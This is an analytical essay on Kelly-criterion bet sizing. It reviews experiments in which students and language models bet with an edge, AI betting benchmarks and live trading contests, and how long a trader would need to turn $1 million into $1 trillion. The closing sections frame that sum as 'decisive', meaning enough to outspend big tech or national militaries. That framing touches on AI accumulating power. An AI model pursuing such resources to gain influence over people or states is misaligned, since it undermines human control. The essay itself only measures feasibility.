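| 1 | 3 in a billion | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 9.8% | 23% |
| 5 | 25% | 39% |
| 6 | 42% | 56% |
| 8 | 72% | 82% |
| 10 | 88% | 94% |

The deadline strategy helps most when time is very short. With one year, it starts at about 2.5 times the Kelly stake and raises the chance of meeting the deadline about a millionfold, though only to 0.3%. With 5.6 years, the trader starts only 4% above the Kelly stake, and the two strategies diverge later.

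A trader who bets to meet the earlier deadline is left with nothing if they miss the goal. After 5.6 years, a full-Kelly trader who doesn't stop at the goal has a median of about 81,000 times the starting sum. The deadline trader has a million times the starting sum in every history where the Kelly trader would be above that median, and nothing in the rest. In the half where the deadline trader loses everything, the Kelly trader typically still has about 3,300 times the starting sum, or $3.3 million from $1,000. Someone who would mind losing this needs a less all-or-nothing goal. *Hedging goals* (Krabichler and Wunsch, 2023) extends Browne's result to investors with different degrees of risk aversion, using measures that account for how far an investor falls short.

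A trader who uses the deadline strategy on a single asset makes the right bets even if they overestimate the edge, because the Sharpe ratio cancels out when the stake is expressed as leverage. But they will overestimate their chance of success. If they think the ratio is 2 and it is actually 1, their chance of reaching the goal in 5.6 years is 0.9%, not 50%. Betting full Kelly on the same mistaken estimate gives a 0.4% chance by that date.

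The formula also assumes that prices never jump and that the trader can borrow without limit. If the best available asset has a standard deviation of 10% a year and a Sharpe ratio of 2, the Kelly leverage is 20. A trader betting to meet a deadline, with a tenth of the goal and one month left, would need leverage of about 61, so a sudden fall of 2% would wipe them out.

These assumptions favour the trader, so at a constant Sharpe ratio of 2, no strategy gives better than even odds of a millionfold gain in less than 5.6 years. Betting to meet a deadline instead of maximising growth therefore saves about ten months, or 12% of the wait under full Kelly. For a thousandfold gain, it cuts the wait from 3.0 years to 2.4, or by about a fifth. A full-Kelly trader who raised their Sharpe ratio from 2 to 2.14 by forecasting better would also reach even odds of a millionfold gain in 5.6 years, without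 staking everything on one date.

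## Experiments that gave people and AI models an edge

A bettor who loses money in a real market may lack an edge, or may have one but bet the wrong amounts. To separate these explanations, some experimenters give people an edge, by telling them a coin's exact bias or showing them the next day's news, and then watch how they bet.

### A coin that lands heads 60% of the time

Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people $25 each to bet on a simulated coin for 30 minutes. Most were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms. The instructions stated in bold that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. Players could bet about 300 times, staking any part of their balance on heads or tails each time. They kept their final balance up to a maximum of $250, which they learned about only when they placed a bet that would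 reach it if they won.

Betting the Kelly stake of 20% doubles wealth about every three and a half minutes at the game's pace. Without a maximum payout, the median Kelly bettor would have turned $25 into about $10,500 in half an hour. Haghani and Dewey's simulations show that, with the payout capped at $250, anyone who steadily staked between 10% and 20% on heads had a 95% chance of reaching the cap.

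Only 21% of the players reached the $250 maximum payout, even though Haghani and Dewey counted everyone who reached $200. Another 28% went bust, meaning they finished with less than $2. The average payout was $91, compared with almost $240 for betting a constant fraction of the bankroll.

The players staked an average of 15% of their balance. Betting that share on heads every time would have given them 94% of the maximum growth rate. But they switched between tiny bets and huge ones, and 18 of them staked everything on a single flip. Some raised their stakes after losses to win the money back. Two thirds of the players bet on tails at least once, and those who bet on tails most often were more likely to do so after a run of heads. Only five players had heard of the Kelly criterion. It didn't seem to help two of them, one of whom had only broken even after about 100 flips.

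The $25 stake was a small part of the players' wealth, so they had reason to take more risk than they would with their savings. That can't explain the bets on tails, and it doesn't really explain the bankruptcies. In the simulations, a player who always staked 40%, double the Kelly fraction, still had about a 70% chance of reaching the maximum, because the maximum was only ten times the starting sum and large swings often push a bankroll that high. The real players did much worse than this simulated player.

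### Tomorrow's front page

Haghani's investment firm, Elm Wealth, later ran a harder test, in which players knew the news in advance but had to work out what it meant for prices. The writer Nassim Taleb had claimed that an investor who got the news a day early would go bust within a year. The firm's *When a Crystal Ball Isn’t Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) describes how 118 young adults, nearly all graduate students in finance or business, played the "Crystal Ball" game for money in November 2023.

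Each player started with $50, and the maximum payout was $100. Players saw 15 front pages of the Wall Street Journal, one from each year between 2008 and 2022, with all price moves blacked out. For example, a player who saw Wednesday's paper, which reports Tuesday's events, could trade at Monday's closing prices, and the game closed the position at Tuesday's closing prices. Players could buy or sell short the S&P 500 and 30-year Treasury bonds, with up to 50 times leverage on each and no trading costs. Elm Wealth drew all the days from the more volatile half of trading days, and two thirds of the days drawn had an employment report or a Federal Reserve announcement.

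The average payout was $51.62, and 16% of the players went bust. They called the direction correctly on 51.5% of their trades. They were right on 56% of their bond trades but only 48% of their stock trades, and they traded stocks more often and with more leverage. Their total leverage was above 20 on about 30% of the days they traded. They didn't bet more when they were more likely to be right.

The $100 maximum limits what we can learn about bet sizing from these results. A player without an edge could expect a payout of about $50 whatever they staked, so one who cared only about the average payout had no reason to bet cautiously.

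Elm Wealth also invited five senior traders from banks and hedge funds, and all five made money. Their average gain was 130% and their median gain 60%. They called 63% of their trades correctly, passed up about a third of the opportunities and bet heavily on a few days.

Elm Wealth attributes the difference mostly to the professionals' better sizing, but its own figures point more towards forecasting. It calculates that the students would have gained 10% on average with constant leverage of 6 on stocks and 8 on bonds, which is roughly full Kelly for someone who is right 55% of the time. None of them would have gone bust, but their average gain would still have been far below the professionals' 130%. By the square law for even-money bets, someone who is right 63% of the time can grow about 75 times as fast as someone who is right 51.5% of the time. Some of the professionals' advantage also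 came from knowing which days to skip, which takes forecasting skill as much as sizing skill. With five people and 15 days, the experiment can't separate the effects of forecasting and sizing.

### Language models with the same advantage

*Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (Bell, Haghani and White, June 2026) reports how language models played the game. It covers base and high-reasoning versions of three models: Claude (Sonnet 4.6, then Opus 4.7), Gemini (2.5 Flash, then 2.5 Pro) and ChatGPT (GPT-5, then GPT-5 with reasoning effort set to high). For Grok, it gives results only for the base version, Grok 4 Fast Reasoning. The models received the text of the front pages and started with $1 million of play money. The prompt asked them to play as a typical middle-aged, wealthy American investor whose bankroll was all of their financial wealth, with a pension to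 cover basic needs.

Bell and colleagues report the base models' average results over ten plays of the 15 days. In another round, they told the high-reasoning models and the standard Grok to "read" Haghani and White's book on how much to invest, *The Missing Billionaires*, before playing.

| Model | Correct calls | Average leverage (stocks, bonds) | Daily Sharpe ratio | Daily standard deviation | Average final wealth ($ million) |
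|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, base | 60.7% | 10.8, 7.8 | 0.31 | 33.3% | 2.59 |
| ChatGPT, base | 54.3% | 6.9, 5.6 | 0.21 | 19.4% | 1.47 |
| Grok, base | 48.8% | 11.9, 11.3 | 0.12 | 34.8% | 0.97 |
| Gemini, base | 42.3% | 11.7, 11.2 | 0.02 | 38.5% | 0.49 |
| Claude, high reasoning | 67.9% | 5.2, 3.8 | 0.50 | 19.5% | 3.34 |
| ChatGPT, high reasoning | 62.6% | 6.1, 5.3 | 0.34 | 27.0% | 2.76 |
| Gemini, high reasoning | 55.3% | 14.6, 17.6 | 0.16 | 53.3% | 0.53 |
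| Claude, after the book | 65.3% | 1.7, 1.1 | 0.47 | 4.8% | 1.37 |
| ChatGPT, after the book | 61.5% | 1.1, 1.0 | 0.32 | 4.1% | 1.20 |
| Gemini, after the book | 57.9% | 3.3, 3.7 | 0.22 | 9.9% | 1.30 |
| Grok, after the book | 46.8% | 2.2, 1.9 | 0.14 | 6.3% | 1.12 |

Gemini and Grok could be wrong more than half the time and still have a positive Sharpe ratio, because they made more on their correct calls than they lost on the wrong ones.

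These figures are enough to compare each model with a Kelly bettor. At full Kelly, the standard deviation of wealth equals the Sharpe ratio, so a model with a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.50 bets full Kelly if its wealth has a standard deviation of 50% a day. Dividing a model's actual standard deviation by its Sharpe ratio gives its stake as a multiple of full Kelly. The growth rate is the mean daily return minus half the variance. The table below uses the reported mean returns, which are more precise than the rounded Sharpe ratios.

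| Model | Stake as a multiple of full Kelly | Growth rate per day | Growth rate per day at full Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, base | 1.1 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| ChatGPT, base | 1.0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Grok, base | 2.7 | −0.016 | 0.008 |
| Gemini, base | 15 | −0.064 | 0.0003 |
| Claude, high reasoning | 0.4 | 0.078 | 0.125 |
| ChatGPT, high reasoning | 0.8 | 0.055 | 0.057 |
| Gemini, high reasoning | 3.4 | −0.059 | 0.012 |
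| Claude, after the book | 0.10 | 0.021 | 0.105 |
| ChatGPT, after the book | 0.13 | 0.012 | 0.050 |
| Gemini, after the book | 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| Grok, after the book | 0.4 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

High-reasoning Gemini is the clearest example of how overbetting loses money. It lost about half its money even though its forecasts earned an average of 8.3% a day, almost as much as high-reasoning ChatGPT's. High-reasoning Claude bet well under the Kelly amount and more than tripled its money. Betting the full Kelly amount on the same forecasts would have multiplied its money by about 6.5, if the formula for continuous trading holds at such high leverage. After the book, Claude's forecasts were almost as good as before, but the growth rate of its money fell by nearly three quarters.

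Base Claude and ChatGPT bet almost exactly full Kelly, which is close to ideal for a bettor who only wants the fastest growth, but Bell and colleagues conclude that all the base models took far too much risk. They use a rule called the Merton share, which sets the standard deviation of wealth equal to the Sharpe ratio divided by a coefficient of risk aversion. A coefficient of 1 gives full Kelly, and they assume that a typical wealthy investor has a coefficient between 2 and 4, which gives half to quarter Kelly. This is a fair reading of the prompt, since the models were supposed to be managing someone's entire savings. By that standard, high-reasoning Claude bet about the right amount before reading the book and too little afterwards.

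Base Claude probably sized its stock bets well by luck. Base Claude, Grok and Gemini all used average leverage of 11 or 12 on stocks, though their Sharpe ratios ranged from 0.02 to 0.31. That leverage was ruinous for Gemini but right for Claude, because Claude's forecasts turned out better. The Economist's *Why ChatGPT, Claude and finance students still struggled to profit on sharemarket* also calls the two profitable models lucky as well as skilful in their sizing. Base Claude sometimes held 20 times its capital in stocks, so a 5% move against it would have wiped it out. American shares have moved by more than 5% on 23 days since 2000.

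When Bell and colleagues asked all four base models to play the 60% coin game, each gave an excellent answer based on the Kelly criterion. But they failed to apply it when they had to estimate the edge themselves.

#### How much 15 days can show

A daily Sharpe ratio measured over 15 days has a standard error of about 0.26 (one divided by the square root of 15). Base Claude's ratio of 0.31 is only slightly more than one standard error above zero, and high-reasoning Claude's 0.50 is about two.

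Playing the game ten times adds little information, because the models made nearly the same bets each time. On one of the days, base Claude shorted stocks worth exactly eight times its capital in all ten plays. Multiplying its average positions by the actual price moves reproduces its final wealth almost exactly, and shows that two days produced the whole profit. On the better day, Claude was short stocks worth 19 times its capital and held bonds worth 14 times its capital. Stocks fell 3.5% and bonds rose 2.7%, which doubled its money. It gained 48% on the other day, and the remaining 13 days together would have lost it about 14%.

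The models may also have remembered what markets did after some of the front pages, which all date from 2022 or earlier and so could predate the end of their training data. Bell and colleagues told the models to use only general knowledge and reasoning, and monitored the reasoning of every model except Grok. No model came close to calling every move correctly, so the models probably didn't remember all of the days, but remembering some could have raised their hit rates. The newspaper's wording may also hint at the market's move. According to Elm Wealth's earlier report, journalists often describe the same employment figures as weak or strong depending on how the bond market reacted.

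The game has no trading costs, and the players' orders never move prices. The days are more volatile than usual, so the same leverage earned more than it would on ordinary days. If high-reasoning Claude's ratio of 0.50 held on every trading day, its annual ratio would be about 8, far above the ratios of 1 and 2 in the earlier examples. But each forecast used real news from the next day. The game therefore roughly measures the value of knowing the headlines early, and a model that had to predict them would earn less.

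### Other tests of bet sizing by language models

*KellyBench*, published in April 2026, required AI models to find an edge without help. Each model bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season, starting with the equivalent of £100,000 and using bookmakers' odds with a margin of about 5%. It received decades of match data, wrote its own forecasting software and had to place at least one bet, however small, on each of about 120 match days. Each model went through the season five times.

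| Model | Average return | Best season | Worst season |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −8% | +34% | −33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11% | +22% | −45% |
| GLM-5 | −52% | −14% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66% | +34% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −90% | −78% | −100% |

The main problem was forecasting. All five models' probabilities for the bets they placed were less accurate than the probabilities implied by the odds. One GPT-5.4 run identified this problem and bet a penny on 60% of match days.

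Poor bet sizing made the losses worse. Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, but in seven of the 25 runs the model wrote the Kelly formula into its software and never used it. Kimi K2.5 staked 98% of its remaining money on one match because of a garbled command.

One Claude Opus 4.6 run applied the formula correctly to a bad forecast. In the opening match, newly promoted Burnley played the champions, Manchester City. The odds implied a 12.5% chance that Burnley would win, but Claude's software estimated 40%. At that estimate, full Kelly would have been about 32% of the bankroll. Claude bet a quarter of that and placed two smaller bets on the same match. It lost all three bets, and almost 13% of its money, on the first day. It then rebuilt its model to rely more on the bookmakers' odds and finished that season close to break-even.

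*KellyBench* also tested a person with two years' experience of modelling football, who spent a week on the task and made 5.1% on 39 bets. This person's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money, so the profit is weak evidence of an edge. Memorized results are a problem here too. GPT-5.4 recalled the score of the Burnley match before betting on it, though it then followed its software's recommendation.

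*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) finds the same weakness when researchers apply the Kelly formula to language models' forecasts in prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. The formula sizes bets as if every disagreement between the model and the market were a real edge. For many models, a few large losses on bets where the model was mistaken took the return to −100%.

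*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested four models on matches that had not yet been played, so they could not recall the results. The models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament about a day before kick-off and staked up to $100 of virtual money on each. They agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches, and none had more accurate probabilities overall than the betting market. Their returns still ranged from −18% for Claude Opus 4.8 to +10% for Grok. Claude placed 58% of its bets against the market's favourite, while Grok almost always backed it. Favourites did unusually well in this tournament, and staking $100 on every favourite also returned 10%, so Grok's profit is weak evidence of skill.

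Ding and colleagues call Grok's staking "Kelly-like" because it bet more when its confidence was higher. But its stakes correlated only weakly (0.13) with its stated edge. The rules also gave each model a fresh $100 for every match, so winnings never compounded. Like Kelly's gambler with the weekly dollar, a model under these rules earns most on average by staking the full amount whenever it has an edge and nothing otherwise. The test therefore shows how well models choose when to bet, but not how well they would size their bets with a growing bankroll.

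There is some evidence that models can match stakes to their edge. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet play coins on their own yes-or-no predictions. Qwen 3 Max came closest to Kelly betting, with large stakes on easy questions and tiny ones where it was unsure, but it was inconsistent and in one round staked the minimum on every question. Grok 4 and Mistral Large 2 were more erratic, and in three runs they staked slightly more coins than they had.

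The Kelly stake is zero when a bet has no edge, but some AI models keep betting. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six mostly small, older models $100 to play a slot machine that wins 30% of the time and pays three times the stake, an average loss of 10 cents per dollar bet. With bets fixed at $10, no model went bankrupt in more than 3.1% of its games. When the models could choose any stake from $5 to $100, their bankruptcy rates rose to between 5% and 72%. In a follow-up, Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt in 5% of games when it picked one stake at the start, and in 85% when it could pick again every round. Part of this gap arises because the model usually stopped at its first loss when it couldn't change the stake.

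Better instructions reduced the losses in several of these tests. Lee and colleagues found that telling the models to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between fixed and free stakes. In *KellyBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 0.7% on average over three runs in which it could read the experts' scoring criteria, though the criteria covered forecasting as well as staking. Developers can also let software set bet sizes instead of the model. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) studied two groups of live trading agents whose leverage stayed fixed while volatility changed almost sixfold. It recommends that the surrounding software adjust leverage to recent volatility.

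## Edges and growth rates measured in real betting and trading

Most of the experiments in the previous section gave people and AI models an edge. In real markets, bettors have to find their own, and outsiders can usually judge that edge only from a record of profits. Luck can also produce a good record, especially a short one.

### Thorp's sports bets

In 1993 a young computer scientist told Thorp about a sports betting system he had developed. Thorp put up $50,000 to test it, used the Kelly rule to estimate the stakes, and had someone who could pass for a novice place the bets in Nevada. They bet on 101 days in the first four and a half months of 1994, usually five to fifteen times a day, and made $123,000. The system had forecast a profit of about $89,000, but Thorp had kept its estimates low to avoid overbetting.

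The bankroll grew 3.5-fold, at a rate of 0.012 per betting day, or one doubling every 56 betting days. Thorp puts the typical edge at about 6%, the same as for the 53% coin, and uses it to calculate that the bettors staked about $2 million in total. The 6% therefore comes from the system's forecasts, not from the results.

Suppose they placed 1,000 bets of $2,000 each at roughly even money. The standard deviation of the total profit would be about $63,000 (2,000 × √1,000). The actual profit was about two standard deviations above zero. It beat the forecast by $34,000, a difference that could easily be luck. On a typical bankroll of $100,000, a $2,000 bet is a third of the Kelly stake for a 6% edge. Someone who stakes 2% on the 53% coin typically multiplies their money by 2.7 in 1,000 bets, close to the system's forecast of 2.8. Full Kelly would typically multiply it by about 6.

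At the pace of the test, the bankroll would have grown 27-fold in a year, but Thorp stopped because the system earned less than his other operations. It also needed someone in Nevada to carry large amounts of cash and winning tickets between casinos, which he thought very risky.

### Thorp's partnership and a company's portfolio

Thorp's investment partnership provides much stronger evidence of an edge, because its record covers 28 and a half years. It gained 39.9% in its first 20 months, while the Dow Jones index rose 4.2%. Over the whole period it returned 20% a year with a standard deviation of 6%, and its returns had almost no correlation with the market. (At that rate $10,000 would have become about $1.8 million, not the $18 million Thorp reports.) If Treasury bills paid 6%, his rough figure elsewhere in the chapter, the partnership's yearly Sharpe ratio was (0.20 − 0.06)/0.06 ≈ 2.3.

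At full Kelly, this ratio implies a growth rate of 2.8 a year, or a doubling every three months. The partnership's money actually grew at 0.18 a year and doubled every 3.8 years. To bet full Kelly, Thorp would have had to make every position about 39 times as large, and a 2.6% loss on the original portfolio would then have wiped out the capital. Applying S²/2 to the Sharpe ratio of a hedged fund like this one can overestimate its growth more than tenfold.

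Thorp also reports that the money of the company for which Art Quaife calculated a Kelly portfolio grew faster than the 0.62 a year Quaife had calculated with limited borrowing. The recommendation, in August 1997, was to borrow as much as the portfolio was worth, then hold three quarters of the total in Berkshire Hathaway and a quarter in BioTime, a biotechnology company. The board did nothing at first, then sold some BioTime shares in October and bought more Berkshire Hathaway in February. Thorp compares three policies over the period of about seven and a half months to the end of March 1998.

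| Policy | Gain | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| What the company did | 73.5% | 0.89 |
| Recommended portfolio, no further trades | 117.6% | 1.25 |
| Recommended portfolio, rebalanced once in October | 199.4% | 1.77 |

Both shares rose by more than 60% in this period, so even the company's own policy beat the calculated rate. Under Quaife's assumptions, a gain of 117.6% is only about one standard deviation above the typical result, so the episode is consistent with the theory but is a very weak test of it. Thorp estimates that borrowing would normally have added about 22% of the portfolio's starting value. The largest gain also depends partly on hindsight, because its calculation includes a rebalancing three days before the company sold BioTime shares at what turned out to be a good price.

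### How long a record has to be

Like the error in an average return, the error in a measured Sharpe ratio shrinks with the square root of the length of the record. For a yearly ratio measured over T years, the standard error is roughly

1/√T

This error depends on the length of the record, so recording profits every hour instead of every day doesn't reduce it. A trader whose true ratio is S needs about (2/S)² years to show a result two standard errors above zero. That is four years for a ratio of 1 and one year for a ratio of 2. Thorp's formula for the time until a trader is reliably ahead gives the same answer when the stakes are small.

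Contests and news reports make the problem worse by drawing attention to the winners. The last column of the table shows the average Sharpe ratio of the luckiest of eight independent traders with no skill.

| Length of record | Standard error of the yearly Sharpe ratio | Best of eight traders without skill |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Two months | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| One year | 1.0 | 1.4 |
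| Five years | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 28.5 years | 0.19 | 0.27 |

The ratio of 2.3 for Thorp's partnership is about 12 standard errors above zero, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The winner of a small contest, however, should expect a ratio of 7.3 after two weeks from luck alone. Taken at face value, that ratio would imply a growth rate of about 26 a year, with the winner's money doubling every ten days.

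Growth rates estimated from track records are too high on average, even when the records weren't chosen for their success. Noise in the measured annual Sharpe ratio S makes S²/2 overstate the maximum growth rate by an average of 1/(2T), where T is the length of the record in years. The average overstatement is 0.1 a year for a five-year record, 0.5 for a one-year record and 13 for a two-week record.

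### Bits in the Korean stock market

Another way to measure an edge, based on Kelly's theory, is to estimate how many bits a signal carries about future returns. Kang (2026), in *Information Propagation Across Investor Types*, did this for the 100 largest suitable Korean shares over 1,231 trading days from January 2020 to February 2025. The Korean exchange publishes how much of each share foreign, institutional and individual investors buy and sell every day. Kang built two signals from each group's trades and estimated the mutual information between each signal and the next day's overall market return.

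The estimated mutual information was 0.0000 bits for all six signals. Since this limits the extra growth a signal can provide, Kang concludes that a bettor with these signals can do no better than the risk-free rate of 3.5% a year, at which money doubles in 20 years.

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. Kang's formula adds bits per day directly to a yearly interest rate. The correct conversion multiplies the bits by 0.693 and by about 240 trading days. If the signals were as informative as the 53% coin, which carries 0.0026 bits, Kang's formula would give a growth rate of 3.8% a year when the true limit was about 47%. The mistake doesn't matter if the information is exactly zero, but 1,231 days are too few to establish that. Over that many days, a forecaster who is right 53% of the time is only about two standard errors above chance. The software probably also rounded negative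 estimates up to zero, since six estimates are exactly zero.

Kang also states that no method using these signals can predict the market's direction with more than 52.2% accuracy. But the paper's version of Fano's inequality, which it uses to get this limit, divides by zero when there are only two outcomes. The reported uncertainty of 0.6922, which must be in nats rather than bits, matches a market that moves in its more common direction on 52.2% of days. So 52.2% appears to be the accuracy of guessing that direction every day.

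For individual shares, Kang reports 0.005 to 0.008 units of information per day. That would allow growth of 1.2 to 1.8 a year, in natural-log units, from a single share. This is hard to believe, and the likely explanation is estimation bias. If the method sorts both signals and returns into five groups, random data of this length would give an average estimate of 0.0065 (4 × 4 divided by twice the number of days).

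Kang also tested whether the signals predict which shares will do better than others the next day. The best result was 4.1 standard errors from zero, which suggests a real edge before trading costs. Over 5.1 years, this corresponds to a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 1.8 and a full-Kelly growth rate of about 1.7, also before costs. But a trader who replaced the whole portfolio every day at a cost of 0.1% would pay 24% a year, slightly more than the 23% yearly return that Kang lists for the best signal. The study is fair evidence that these public figures don't help much in predicting the whole market, but it doesn't set a limit on what a forecaster with better information could earn.

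### Live trading contests between language models

Live trading avoids the problem of memorised results. In the best-known contest, Alpha Arena, the startup Nof1 gives each language model $10,000 to trade with.

In the first season, six models traded six cryptocurrencies with leverage for just over two weeks, until 3 November 2025. According to ForkLog (2025), Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489. The other four lost between 42% and 59%, and GPT-5 came last with $4,126. Together the six models lost 30% of their money. (Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts ChatGPT's loss at 63%.)

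A week before the contest ended, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated traders who bought and sold the same assets at random with similar leverage, and about 10% of them did as well as the best model at that point. With six independent random traders, the chance that at least one does this well is 47%. Qwen then lost at least 39% in a week. If weekly swings of that size were typical, the standard deviation of its returns was around 300% a year and its yearly Sharpe ratio was about 3, with a standard error of almost 5. Nof1 itself warned in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that early successes might be luck.

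ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports on a later round, in which eight models traded American technology shares in four two-week contests. The models lost about a third of their capital overall, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. If the results had been independent coin tosses, six or fewer would have been profitable about once in 3,700 tries, but they weren't independent, because the models traded similar shares over short periods. Heavy trading probably contributed to the losses. Under the same prompt, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418, and Grok had the best result of the round.

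FT Alphaville's *Claude, make me rich* argues that a chatbot has no edge because it imitates the average investor, who has none. This may explain why a model with a simple prompt does badly, but it is less convincing for systems with better data and tools. Nof1's founder considers such data and tools essential for making money. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, thinks the same models would do better inside a good hedge fund, with proprietary research and faster execution.

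In Flat Circle's survey of 11 such contests, at least one model made money in every contest, but the median model made money in only two, so looking only at winners is misleading. A model that does well in one contest can also lose money in another. In a live currency-trading test by HKU Business School, Qwen again did best, gaining 9.9%, but DeepSeek, the runner-up in the first season of Alpha Arena, lost 15.1%. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) finds that the models with the highest scores for general ability aren't the best traders.

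Somewhat longer tests have the same weakness. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports two months of live trading in two stocks and two cryptocurrencies, and converts the returns to yearly rates. This turns a 10% gain over 42 trading days into 77% a year, but the standard error of the yearly Sharpe ratio is still 2.4.

### Forecasting accuracy and profit

AI systems have made faster progress in forecasting than in trading. In February, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, said its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between AI systems and skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth.

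The cup had hundreds of entrants, who forecast events up to four months ahead, such as the price of oil. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winning developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and at most a few thousand dollars on his system. The human entrants may not have been the best in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournament results to exhibition matches. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can only reproduce average opinions.

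A tournament rewards forecasters for beating the other entrants, not the market price. Accurate forecasts may not beat the market price either. ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of companies' earnings estimates 68% of the time in a test by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha. If someone offered even-money bets on those predictions, a full-Kelly bettor would double their money about every ten bets. But share prices may already reflect whatever makes the estimates predictable, in which case the forecasts give no edge in trading the shares.

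*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) measures profit directly by having language models bet on events in prediction markets. All 23 models had negative Sharpe ratios. The best was −0.013 per event, for OpenAI's o3, followed by −0.021 for GPT-5. With 1,000 independent events, the standard error would be about 0.03, so the best models may have broken even, which would imply a maximum growth rate of zero. These models predate the tournament successes of 2026, so the result is weak evidence about the newest systems.

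Newer evidence comes from FutureSearch, the company whose system came fifth in the Metaculus Cup. Hindustan Times reports that it bets on the prediction market Kalshi when its AI's forecast differs from the market price, and that its $100,000 portfolio had gained 6% since June. Over roughly three months, that is a growth rate of 0.23 a year and a doubling time of three years. If the portfolio's standard deviation is 20% a year, its Sharpe ratio is about 1.2 with a standard error of 2, so the result could easily be luck. A portfolio of bets on likely outcomes can also rise steadily for months before a large loss.

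Public records may also miss the best traders. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, writes that no AI trading bot he follows has shown a lasting edge. But he expects anyone who finds one to trade on it quietly, so "you will not hear about it for a while".

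## Time to reach a decisive sum at a constant edge

No public record establishes how high a Sharpe ratio an AI forecaster could sustain, but we can calculate how long a trader with any given ratio would take to make a fortune. The simplest calculation assumes that the ratio stays the same however rich the trader becomes. This understates the time, because profits eventually stop growing in proportion to wealth.

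### How much money would be decisive

No fixed sum is decisive. Money changes who holds power only if it buys things that rivals can't match, and only if governments let the owner spend it. The budgets of the largest companies and armies are a rough guide to how much would be needed.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined investment plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion. Anyone who wanted to outspend all four combined on data centres and equipment would need at least that much for one year and probably more for the next. Bank of America thinks the largest cloud companies could invest as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026).

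Military budgets are similar in size. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that tracks them, estimates that the United States spent $954 billion in 2025, China $336 billion and the whole world $2.89 trillion. American spending may soon be higher. In July, the House of Representatives passed a $1.15 trillion defense bill for the 2027 budget year (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The Trump administration wants about $1.45 trillion for that year (MeriTalk, *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*).

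A target of $1 trillion is therefore a reasonable round number, but it would match American military spending for only about a year. Ten years at the 2025 level would cost $9.5 trillion. The owner might also struggle to spend the money quickly. Microsoft recently cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Sums of this size can also disappear without much political effect. The four technology companies lost $900 billion in market value on one Thursday in late October, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

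### Years to $1 trillion

Thorp's formula for the expected number of bets also gives the average time in years, if g is the growth rate per year:

time = ln(target / start) / g

It is exact for continuous trading at a constant edge and a good approximation for a long series of small bets. On the logarithmic scale, the distance to $1 trillion is 13.8 from $1 million and 4.6 from $10 billion. If cash earns no interest, g is S²/2 at full Kelly and three quarters of that at half Kelly, which gives these average times in years:

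| Yearly Sharpe ratio | $1 million, full Kelly | $1 million, half Kelly | $10 billion, full Kelly | $10 billion, half Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 37 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

A trader who starts with $10 billion instead of $1 million has 10,000 times as much money but still needs a third of the time to reach a decisive sum. Doubling the Sharpe ratio helps more, cutting the time to a quarter.

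The bottom row is implausible because no market could pay out the profits it implies. With a ratio of 10, a full-Kelly trader would turn one cent into $1 trillion in less than eight months, so the assumption of a constant edge must fail long before then. Even the middle rows require trading in a way that few people would tolerate and few lenders would allow.

### The volatility of full Kelly

At full Kelly, the yearly standard deviation of wealth equals the Sharpe ratio. A trader with a ratio of 3 therefore has a standard deviation of 300% a year, 20 times that of the S&P 500 by Thorp's rough figures. The next table gives the daily standard deviation, using 252 trading days a year, and the median wealth after one year per starting dollar.

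| Yearly Sharpe ratio | Standard deviation per year | Standard deviation per day | Median wealth after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 6% | $1.65 |
| 2 | 200% | 13% | $7.39 |
| 3 | 300% | 19% | $90 |
| 5 | 500% | 31% | $268,000 |

A better forecaster turns $1 million into $1 trillion sooner but has larger daily swings, and should still expect to lose half their bankroll about 14 times along the way.

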